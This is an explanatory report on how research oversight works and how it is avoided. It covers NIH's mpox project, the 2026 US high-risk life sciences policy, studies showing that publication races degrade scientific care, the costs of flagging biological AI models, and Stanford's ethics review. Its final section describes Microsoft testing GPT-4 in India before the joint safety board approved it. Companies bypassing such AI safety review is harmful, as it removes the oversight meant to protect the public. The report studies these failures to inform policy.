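In the second dispute, NIH employed the researcher, funded the project, and reviewed it through its own biosafety committee. Bernard Moss, a NIAID scientist, described a possible experiment on the mpox virus in a 2022 interview with *Science* magazine. The House Energy and Commerce Committee began asking about it that October. Health officials and Moss said the experiment had never taken place and was purely hypothetical, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*.

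Moss's team had submitted the proposal to NIH's biosafety committee, which approved it on June 30, 2015. Citing the House committee's findings, The Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of NIH, reports that HHS confirmed this in a letter dated March 19, 2024. Axios (2024) describes the letter as an admission after repeated denials.

In an interim report published in June 2024, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee accused HHS, NIH and NIAID of having "repeatedly obstructed and misled" the committee over 18 months (The Hill, *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*). The following month, the committee's Republican leaders demanded more documents by August 8 and threatened a subpoena (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents*, 2024).

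A committee's approval doesn't show that anyone carried out the experiment, so the letter is compatible with the agencies' claim that it never happened. It is much harder to reconcile with their claim that the idea was purely hypothetical. The 2017 framework could not have required a referral in 2015, and according to the *Washington Examiner*, mpox fell outside the federal definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential anyway. The more severe strain was nevertheless on the government's list of controlled pathogens, and GAO puts its fatality rate at 10%.

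Moss's team submitted the proposal and a committee considered it, so the investigator did not avoid review. The failure was in what officials later told outsiders. They had reasons to play down a project that could embarrass NIH, but they may also have searched their files badly or distinguished too sharply between approved plans and completed work. The accusers had interests as well. Axios notes that risky virus research was a common theme of House Republican investigations in that session, and the interim report came from the majority's staff alone. The date of the approval and the department's eventual admission don't depend on either side's motives.

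### Committee members with industry ties

University committees are supposed to catch what an investigator misses or leaves out. There is little direct evidence about conflicts of interest on the committees that review pathogen research, but researchers have studied the boards that review medical trials on human volunteers. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues approached a random sample of 893 board members at 100 academic institutions for *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006). About two-thirds replied, so the results cover at most about 600 people. Of these, 36% had at least one financial relationship with industry in the previous year, such as consulting work, royalties or paid speaking.

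Most of those relationships were probably never relevant to a board decision. Seventy-eight members (15.1%) said their board had considered a trial sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by one of its competitors (Imaging Technology News). The Harvard Gazette (2009) later reported that a third of respondents had voted on such a trial at least once. This presumably means a third of the 78, or about 26 people, since most of the others had not faced such a trial in the past year.

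More than 85% of board members said that their colleagues' ties didn't influence decisions, but a third said that their institution had no formal process for disclosing such ties or that they didn't know of one (Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*). In a later survey of board chairs, all those who had recently dealt with a member's conflict said that no conflicted member had voted. The surveys asked different people at different times, but Campbell concluded that many chairs have no idea how their members behave. Another explanation is that chairs keep members with known conflicts from voting, and the conflicted members who do vote are those whose conflicts nobody disclosed.

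Campbell acknowledged that the 2006 survey couldn't show whether industry ties had changed any decision. The survey is also twenty years old, and it covered ties to companies. A member of a university biosafety committee may have no such ties and still work for the institution that will receive the grant.

### The rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy covering both dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. In May 2025 an executive order required the office to revise or replace it, and in June NIH suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", the order's term for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways.

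The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent review of projects that might qualify. The investigator still makes the first judgement, but the policy changes much of the process after that.

| | Framework of 2017 | Policy of July 2026 |
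|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Any biological agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes and cause serious harm to society |
| First judgement | Funding agency, working from the proposal | Investigator, who must attest to it in writing |
| University's part | Committee approval before agency review | Review by at least five members without conflicts of interest; an official certifies each application |
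| Federal review | HHS group; advice only | One independent body for all agencies; advice only, normally within 90 days |
| Projects nobody flagged | HHS group cannot call them in | Independent body may audit up to 25% of "no" answers a year |
| Work without federal money | Outside the framework | Universities with federal life-science funding report it yearly |

The audit matters most for avoidance, because it is the only one of these checks that lets an independent body examine projects the investigator declared harmless. If 10 out of 1,000 "no" answers were wrong, a random audit of 250 would include two or three of them on average. It would miss most of the errors but give the first real estimate of how many there are. However, the policy permits audits without requiring them, and auditors who read only the proposal may overlook whatever the investigator left out.

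A scientist or university that fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. These penalties should deter people who know they are hiding something. They will probably have less effect on investigators who are sure their work is harmless, because those investigators don't expect to be penalised.

Flagging a project has also become riskier for investigators. Under the old framework, they risked delay, extra conditions or a refusal, but the agency could still fund the work. Now federal agencies cannot fund any project that meets the definition of dangerous research. Even a project that might qualify needs a full risk-benefit assessment, a safety plan and perhaps three months of review. The university committee must have no conflicts of interest, yet it writes the assessment with the investigator, and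 the independent body bases its recommendation largely on that document.

The new criteria are not obviously clearer than the old one. They cover research with "a substantial risk" of a listed outcome and research that "could potentially" lead to one. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said in an article on 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. If they are right, cautious scientists may drop harmless projects while confident ones continue to answer "no".

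A replacement for the 2024 policy therefore exists, but agencies must still implement it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, said that paused projects would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. The notice gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance, whereas the policy's opening section gives them 180. Counting from July 20, the deadline is either November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the expected effective date. NIH has also proposed replacing the guidelines behind university biosafety committees, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) set October 19 as the comment deadline for the draft.

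### Private money and computer models

The new policy would close only part of the gap that the Boston dispute exposed. A university with federal life-science funding would have to look for such experiments even in work it had paid for itself, and include them in a yearly report, but it would not need the independent body's opinion before starting them. Institutions without federal money are only encouraged to comply, and warned that not doing so may affect their chances of future funding. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still listed privately funded research among the areas where the government was considering further regulation or legislation.

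The policy also mostly excludes computer models. It applies when researchers plan to make or modify a biological agent in the laboratory based on computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and designing new biological agents on a computer, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will instead monitor developments in AI and biology. The definition of dangerous research also requires work "with a biological agent", so an American group that only trains a model will probably have nothing to flag, even if the model could design a virus that the group could not get federal money to make.

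## The race to publish protein structures: what competition does to academic care

American rules rarely require anyone to flag a purely computational model, so an investigator who does so is usually volunteering. For academics, one of the main deterrents is the delay, because a rival may publish first. Nobody seems to have measured how that fear affects safety reviews, but there is good evidence of how it affects care in general from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

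### Twenty thousand proteins

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) argue that a scientist who delays publishing to improve a project gives rivals more time to finish first. Important projects attract the most rivals, so they expect scientists to rush those projects most and do them worst.

To test this, they used 20,434 entries in the Protein Data Bank, each the first structure that anyone had deposited for a given protein. The archive has unusually good data on four things:

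- **Quality.** Scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and fit a model of its atoms to the result. The archive records how much detail the X-rays captured, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside as a check, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. Hill and Stein combined the three into one index.
- **Speed.** They counted the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit. This leaves out the months a team may spend growing the crystal, so they interpret their results on speed more cautiously.
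- **Competition.** The archive keeps a new structure hidden until about the time of publication. If a second team deposited the same protein before the first team's structure became public, the two were in a race.
- **Potential.** They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

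The predictions explained about 18% of the variation in citations. Potential is therefore a rough measure of importance, but scientists choosing a project don't know its future citations either.

### Faster and worse

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. For ordinary university and company laboratories, the chance of a race was about 6% for low-potential proteins and nearly 4 percentage points higher for high-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months (11%) sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

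The difference has practical consequences. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were less detailed than a published guideline recommends for designing drugs.

When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the more important projects were still about half a standard deviation lower in quality, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. The same person apparently takes less care over a more important project, so the quality gap does not seem to be just a result of careless scientists preferring fashionable proteins.

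A more serious alternative explanation is that important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for molecular size, which predicts difficulty fairly well, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. But size doesn't capture every kind of difficulty, so Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who had less reason to race.

### Scientists with less reason to race

Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams that aim to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and share the results. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less to lose if a rival publishes first. If structures of important proteins were of lower quality only because those proteins are harder to solve, quality should fall equally steeply with importance for both kinds of team.

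Quality was lower for high-potential proteins than for low-potential ones in both ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups, but the drop was 0.4 standard deviations larger in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. The two kinds of team did about equally well on unimportant proteins. Ordinary laboratories also worked faster when a protein was important, whereas structural-genomics groups took slightly longer.

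The comparison wasn't randomised. Structural-genomics groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins, and the estimate of 0.4 assumes that any hidden difficulty affected both kinds of team equally. The estimate could also be too low, because structural-genomics groups do sometimes publish and may race a little too. Speed also doesn't always mean carelessness. Structural-genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper.

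Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey that asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Some were told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that a rival was unlikely. Among the 309 who replied, the first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The groups differed much less in the quality checks they planned. An index of six checks was 3.4% lower in the first group, although the difference was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

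A survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences gave similar results. Respondents in every field expected to finish sooner if they had a rival, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. Only about one in twelve of the scientists contacted replied, and people may be reluctant to admit to cutting corners. Even so, the direction of the effect doesn't seem unique to protein research.

Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap with improved versions, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeat experiments were done to fix earlier structures. A rushed release of a dangerous AI model could be much harder to correct, because nobody can take back published weights.

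### What losing a race costs

A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had finished their work before either result was public. The losing, or "scooped", paper received 21% fewer citations and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published. The races were far from winner-take-all, since losers still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

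Scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the loss was larger for novices (34%) than for veterans (16%). Reputation also affected how citations were divided between the competing teams. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, whereas an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A young investigator at a little-known university therefore seems to have the most to lose from a delay.

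Scientists also overestimate the danger. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical paper that a rival might beat into print:

| | Scientists' estimate | Measured in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing paper still gets published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

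Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations using the scientists' estimates, about 25 times the 0.6% loss using the measured values.

The measured figures cover only the final stage, when both teams had completed their research. A review before training would delay a model much earlier, when there is more time for a rival to appear and a loser is less likely to get into a leading journal. A loser at that stage can also change direction, for example by adding new analysis. The loss from an early delay could be well above 0.6%, but an investigator's estimate of it is probably still unreliable.

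### From scientific quality to safety review

The protein studies measured the quality of scientific work. None of the scientists had to decide whether to report a danger, so the results can't show how many investigators would avoid a safety review under pressure.

Competition may harm safety reviews more than it harms the quality of protein structures. A scientist who skips a quality check risks publishing an embarrassing error, but the risks of skipping a safety review fall mostly on other people. Colleagues can also look up a structure's quality, but they may never learn that someone skipped a safety review. However, penalties could make a required review harder to skip than a voluntary check, and some people who would rush an experiment would never knowingly hide a danger.

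The link between importance and haste is especially troubling for biological models. A model that predicts how a virus will evade vaccines may be valuable for the same reason it is dangerous, and it would probably attract rivals. For comparison, the first paper on the structure of the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 was cited more than 10,000 times in five years. If investigators working on biological models behave like structural biologists, they will feel the most pressure to skip a review on some of the projects that need it most.

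### The price of a flag

Flagging a biological model before training could cost an investigator's group money through staff time, delay, safeguards that reviewers recommend, and harm to its next grant application.

The most expensive safeguard may be managed access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own server and controls who can use it. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) calls the cost prohibitive for the academic groups that commonly develop such models. Rivera warns that managed access would make it harder for other scientists to build on a model, and thinks it is probably wrong for the current generation of models.

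The survey of structural biologists gives a rough estimate of the cost of the delay. Suppose the investigator values the paper at $500,000 in future funding and career prospects, and losing the race reduces that value in proportion to the citations lost. Suppose also that the 27% chance of losing is spread evenly over four months. A 30-day review then adds 6.75 percentage points of risk. If losing the race means losing 59% of the citations, the delay appears to cost $19,900. Using the measured figures, it would cost about $800.

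The effect of a flag on the next grant is the hardest to estimate. After the 2025 pause on pathogen projects, an investigator could reasonably worry that a flag would get their work labeled dangerous. When most applications fail anyway, a flag can't lower the chance of success by much, but a grant lost because of a flag is also harder to replace.

The following prices are invented, apart from the survey percentages behind the cost of the delay.

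| Cost | Assumption | Investigator | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 100 hours at $80 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Delay | 30 days; $1,000 a day for society | $19,900 | $30,000 |
| Managed access | 25% chance of a $100,000 bill | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Next grant | Chance of a $1 million grant falls by 2 points | $20,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$72,900** | **$63,000** |

Society loses nothing on the last line because another group gets the grant, assuming that its project is equally good.

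Although the totals are similar, the benefits differ. Under the inequality in the background section, a review that halves a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss is worth $5 million to society. If a disaster would cost the investigator a career and a laboratory together worth $2 million, the investigator's share of the loss (s) is 0.02%, and the review is worth $1,000 to him or her.

Flagging the model would therefore cost a purely selfish investigator $72,900 and save them $1,000. Under these assumptions, flagging benefits society if the chance of harm is above about 0.0013%, but it benefits the investigator only if the chance is above 7.3%.

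Lowering the cost of flagging a model would help, but not enough. If investigators had accurate beliefs about losing races, the cost would fall to $53,800. Rivera recommends that the Department of Energy's national laboratories expand their computing facilities to host high-risk models, and doing so for free would lower the cost to $28,800. Removing the risk to the next grant would leave $8,800, still nearly nine times what the selfish investigator gains. A penalty for staying silent could close the gap. If staying silent carried a 10% chance of losing $1 million in funding, its expected cost would be $100,000, which is more than the full cost of flagging the model.

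Most scientists aren't purely selfish. An investigator who put the chance of harm at 0.1% and gave the public's losses just 1.5% of the weight of his or her own would value the review at about $75,000 and flag the model. If the same investigator put the chance at 0.01%, the value would fall to $7,500 and he or she would not flag it. A modest concern for others can therefore be enough, unless wishful thinking leads the investigator to underestimate the risk.

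### Industry money

A company sponsor can make safeguards more affordable by paying for computing and managed access, but it may also want a product by a certain date, which makes delay harder. If the company replaces a public funder, nobody at a grant agency reads the proposal and asks for a review.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. At some point, 77 had received a grant or award from a large technology company. They made up 29% of all the professors and 52% of those whose funding the study could establish. Including past jobs and support during graduate training raised these figures to 47% and 84%. Among professors with known funding who had published on the ethics of AI, 58% had received company money directly.

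These figures date from around 2020 and come from four elite universities, which probably attract more company money than most. A single award from years ago also counts the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, but acknowledge that they can't prove the companies intend to influence academics. They argue that professors who need money will adapt their questions to suit whoever provides it, even if nobody asks them to.

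More recent evidence comes from research on language processing, the field behind chatbots. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked author affiliations on 58,687 papers and found that 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers came entirely from companies, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with authors outside industry.

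Bosten and Kleinberg use a strict definition that counts every such paper as having a conflict of interest, but they don't claim that each conflict is a problem. Their method misses university authors who receive company money without a company affiliation. They attribute universities' growing ties to companies largely to the cost of data and computing power, which many universities can't afford alone. They suggest requiring authors to declare conflicts when they submit a paper. The field's main association had no such requirement.

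The two studies suggest that university AI research is exposed to commercial pressure, though neither covers biology or shows that industry money changed a safety decision. An investigator who depends on a company for computing power may have to consider the sponsor's deadline as well as a rival's.

### The viruses that Evo 2 left out

Some developers take precautions voluntarily. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute released with Nvidia and several universities in February 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, as did the data for the original Evo. No American rule required this exclusion.

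The precaution was probably less of a burden than the flag in the example. Filtering a dataset takes some staff time, but it doesn't require waiting for outside reviewers or running a permanent server, and the developers could still publish the weights. The main drawback was weaker performance on the excluded viruses. That loss is tolerable in a general model of DNA, but the same exclusion would end a project to build a model that predicts how human viruses evade vaccines.

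Funding may have made the choice easier. The Arc Institute gives its lead scientists several years of support, so they depend less than most academics on winning the next federal grant, and Nvidia could help with the computing. But the developers may have been unusually concerned about misuse, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Nvidia's involvement also shows that developers can accept industry money and still take a voluntary precaution.

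Leaving out data gives limited protection once the weights are public, because users can train the model further on the missing viruses. Rivera considers excluding data much less effective than controlling access, especially for open models. The Evo developers accepted a real but tolerable loss of performance and avoided the greater sacrifice of restricting who could use their work.

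## Stanford's ethics review as a condition of grant money

The Evo developers took precautions voluntarily, but since 2020 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has released its research grants only after an ethics review of the project. Most of these projects have nothing to do with pathogens, but the arrangement is a working example of a mandatory review before research begins.

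### What human-subjects boards leave out

American universities already had institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in studies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board compares the risks to participants with the expected benefits, but "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". For example, if a team tests a face-recognition system on volunteers, the board checks that the volunteers consented but is not supposed to consider whether a police state might use the finished system.

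Ethics boards don't review much AI research at all. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains that the rules cover research about people, so boards such as Stanford's don't count a study of an algorithm as human-subjects research. Excluding long-range effects from review probably protects scientists from boards that dislike the political implications of their findings, but it leaves nobody responsible for the harm a finished model could do to people outside the study.

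Organisations that build AI seem to have noticed the gap. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, universities, government and non-profits. None thought a human-subjects board was enough. Eight said their organisation had a separate board for algorithms, but three of those boards had no power to decide anything.

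The computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that the Ethics and Society Review began with an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a grant they had failed to win. She remarked that review boards looked at risks to human subjects but not to human society. They then designed the review with several colleagues and persuaded HAI to try it.

### From the statement to the money

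In the first year, the process had six steps:

1. Applicants send a statement of a page or more with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each of these, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score.
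4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, clears some and sends others back.
5. Researchers whose proposals come back reply in writing or talk to one of the panel's chairs. The exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or gives up on finding a solution.
6. The panel sends HAI its recommendation. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money.

One team wanted to measure people's stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team replied by explaining how it would protect its data, but not what should happen once somebody sold the technology. The researchers eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel recommended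 the grant. The review led the team to make a commitment it hadn't planned, but an employer could still build the sensor without the privacy features.

### Results

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all 6 large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller seed grants, 3 of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

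On 26 of the 35 seed grants, panellists raised a risk that didn't appear in the applicants' statement. Researchers mentioned deliberate misuse in 10 statements, and panellists raised it on 8 proposals, apparently ones where the applicants hadn't mentioned it. If so, applicants missed or omitted the issue in almost half of the cases where somebody thought it relevant. That could reflect a conflict of interest, but inexperience is at least as likely, since 92% of the researchers interviewed had never been through a structured ethics review anywhere else.

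Bernstein and his colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. The published version (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Society Review*) reports that 58% of respondents felt the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval: 37% to 77%), and that all were willing to submit future projects.

Stanford HAI (2024) wrote in a letter to the National Science Foundation that, by November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of HAI's projects, second only to bias at 80%.

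In one of these projects, researchers planned a model to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that the model could also help someone design poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel voluntarily. The panel then began to develop its own framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is probably the best evidence that the process can change how researchers handle a serious danger, though the people who run the process reported it.

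### Holding the money

Avoiding the review is expensive because it means giving up the grant. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking up bad uses for their technology. At the $80 an hour assumed in the last section, that is $160 of each person's time. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* offered up to $75,000 per project. Every applicant writes a statement, so nobody has to flag a project. Even an investigator who sincerely believes the work is harmless has to describe its risks, and two other people read the description.

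But the panel's leverage is limited to the value of the grant. A $75,000 grant would barely cover the $72,900 that flagging the imaginary biological model cost its investigator. Anyone who expected the panel to recommend expensive safeguards might apply elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues answer the objection that the review threatens academic freedom by pointing out that researchers can still pursue a project with other money. A researcher could also submit only the harmless part of a project to HAI and pay for the risky part from another account.

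It is harder to stop applicants from downplaying risks, because the panel starts from their own account. In the early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues call this a misunderstanding of the instructions, but one would also expect it from people who want a grant. The team changed the form so that applicants had to say what they would do about each risk, but applicants can still choose mild risks that are easy to address.

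The panel sometimes clears projects despite its objections. One group planned models for analysing satellite and similar images. It acknowledged that authoritarian states might use them for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to build their own. The panellists objected that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it, but they cleared the project without requiring a reply.

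The panellists have interests of their own, because they work for the university that receives the grant and judge colleagues they may need later. The first round of comments is anonymous partly for that second reason. Successful projects also bring in more money. Itoi reports in *Stanford HAI Funds Groundbreaking AI Research Projects* that about $14 million in seed grants had attracted a further $25 million from outside. HAI also decides that it wants to fund a project before the panel sees it.

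Still, a philosophy professor gains little from any one engineering grant, so this conflict seems much milder than that of an investigator or a company. The organisers wanted panellists to coach the applicants, but Bernstein and colleagues found that panellists tended to criticise proposals as academic reviewers do, which also works against leniency.

A larger problem may be that the panel bears almost none of the loss if it makes a mistake. One medical researcher said that a human-subjects board would be in real trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments, and questioned how much authority the new panel should have without similar consequences. Most researchers in the survey still wanted the panel to be able to reject proposals.

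The ethics review may now have more influence over who gets a grant. Both the 2025 call and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* list the ethics panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. If applicants can lose a grant because of a bad review, they have more reason to plan good safeguards, but also to make their risks sound manageable.

### Satisfaction and risk

The survey measured researchers' opinions of the review, which could be favorable even if the review prevented no harm. A review that demanded nothing would probably be popular, but there is some evidence that this doesn't explain the results. Everyone whose proposal the panel had sent back said they would use the process again voluntarily, compared with 63% of those whose proposals it had cleared at once. However, nobody in the survey had lost a grant because of the review.

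Researchers on a third of the projects didn't reply. If the review influenced none of those projects, it influenced about 38% of all projects, compared with 58% of those that replied. The researchers who did reply may have been unusually interested in ethics, and a few had applied to HAI because of the review. Nobody measured their attitudes beforehand or compared them with a group that had no review.

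"Influence" could also mean a very small effect. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four named a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One team reorganised its research around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later. Another said the review might have changed the project if data collection hadn't already finished, which supports reviewing early.

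Among survey respondents, 73% agreed that the review had reduced the chance of public criticism. That matters to a university, but an unsafe project can also escape criticism if nobody outside notices the danger.

Evidence about similar reviews is no better. AI conferences also check papers for ethical problems, usually when the research is complete. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of these checks covered single rounds or ethical practice in general, and did not examine whether the reviews changed research.

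Stanford could learn more by giving the same proposal to two separate panels, or by checking a few years later which promises researchers had kept. Bernstein and colleagues planned to request a short yearly update. For the 2025 grants, HAI required a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but did not list the promised safeguards among the topics to cover.

### Funders outside the university

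An outside funder doesn't share the university's interest in winning the grant, although it wants its projects to succeed. Under Horizon 2020, a former European Union research programme, applicants filled in an ethics checklist and had to provide a detailed annex only if they declared a problem, so declaring nothing saved them work. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that the funder didn't rely on their answers. In one of the two schemes studied, its staff generally pre-screened proposals that appeared unproblematic, and in the other, most shortlisted proposals went straight to at least two independent experts.

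Other funders have made commitments that are harder to assess. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, runs the International Bio Funders Compact, whose members promise to review projects for biosafety and biosecurity before funding them. Several members fund AI-related work, but Hanke and colleagues report that the initiative's recent guidance on these reviews did not yet apply to purely computational projects. A member could therefore keep its promise by reviewing the laboratory work carefully while barely examining the AI model.

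UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, went further in a 2025 statement that named AI among the technologies open to misuse in research on pathogens and toxins. It encourages researchers and institutions to seek independent advice and oversight, but if that advice is optional, the investigator still decides whether to get it. Its funding conditions include provisions on managing misuse, though Hanke and colleagues found no public details of how the funder applies these provisions.

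Many funders don't ask about harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that application forms tend to focus on public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention anything negative. An applicant who volunteers a danger would be competing with others who don't. Stanford HAI's letter recommends that the National Science Foundation ask everyone about possible harms, which would remove that disadvantage.

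Funders can also make safeguards cheaper. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who properly control access to their models, a proposal similar to Rivera's for the national laboratories. The hosting would cover computing costs, but not the legal work or the staff needed to check users.

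Hosting is still mostly a recommendation, and it might not be enough. Carter and Butchello's interviewees pointed out that many funders and most journals require researchers to share data and tools openly. A funder that offered free hosting but kept such a rule would be helping investigators restrict access to a model while requiring them to release it. Some foreign scientists might also distrust a platform run by the American government.

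### Missing expertise and private money

Hanke and colleagues warn that funders, though well placed to require reviews, may lack the expertise to carry them out. The first Stanford panel drew on nine fields, from anthropology to medicine, which suited questions about bias and surveillance. Probably few of its members could have judged whether a protein model would help someone alter a virus. Stanford HAI suggests adding one or two specialist reviewers to an existing panel when a project needs them. But in a small field, those specialists may be the applicant's collaborators or rivals.

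Private money is harder to deal with because a funder can set conditions only on its own grants, as the Boston University dispute showed. Members of the Compact have no control over a company that pays for its own model or a donor who never joined.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie reviews to something else their teams need, such as permission to hire. Teams would then have a strong reason not to skip the review, as they do at Stanford. But the executives who approve new staff usually want the product finished too, and they may have already promised it to customers.

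## Launches at OpenAI and Google, 2022–2025: reviews set against a release date

The executives who set a model's release date at a company usually also decide what to do with the reviewers' findings, whereas the people who review a project at Stanford don't need it finished by a certain day. Outsiders know of several launches between 2022 and 2025 in which the company seems to have put the release date ahead of the review. Most were at OpenAI, where former staff and directors have talked to reporters and some have testified under oath in a lawsuit.

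### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, raised the episode in a 2024 letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

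Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, summarising a later *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead anyway, and that OpenAI's leadership didn't know about the test at the time. Both statements can be true if the advice came from lower down in the company, or if "leadership" means the directors, one of whom heard about the test informally after a board meeting.

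Microsoft's account of its chatbot tests in India changed. Fortune (2023) reported in February that users there appeared to have met Bing's troubled chatbot months before it alarmed a *New York Times* columnist by declaring its love for him. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". It later denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. According to Warren and Trahan's letter, Microsoft reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Madhyamam places the reversal after the *New Yorker* investigation, which was published two years after the letter.

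This was avoidance of review, and it didn't depend on vague rules about when review was required. Neither company seems to have claimed that the test was exempt. Microsoft had the model and could run it without waiting for the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that the model itself posed no huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, 2026).

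Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended early testing in 2023, saying that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab and that a company has to test it with people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises this view. Some faults do appear only in use, which is a good reason to run a small trial, but the safety board could have considered that reason and approved the trial.

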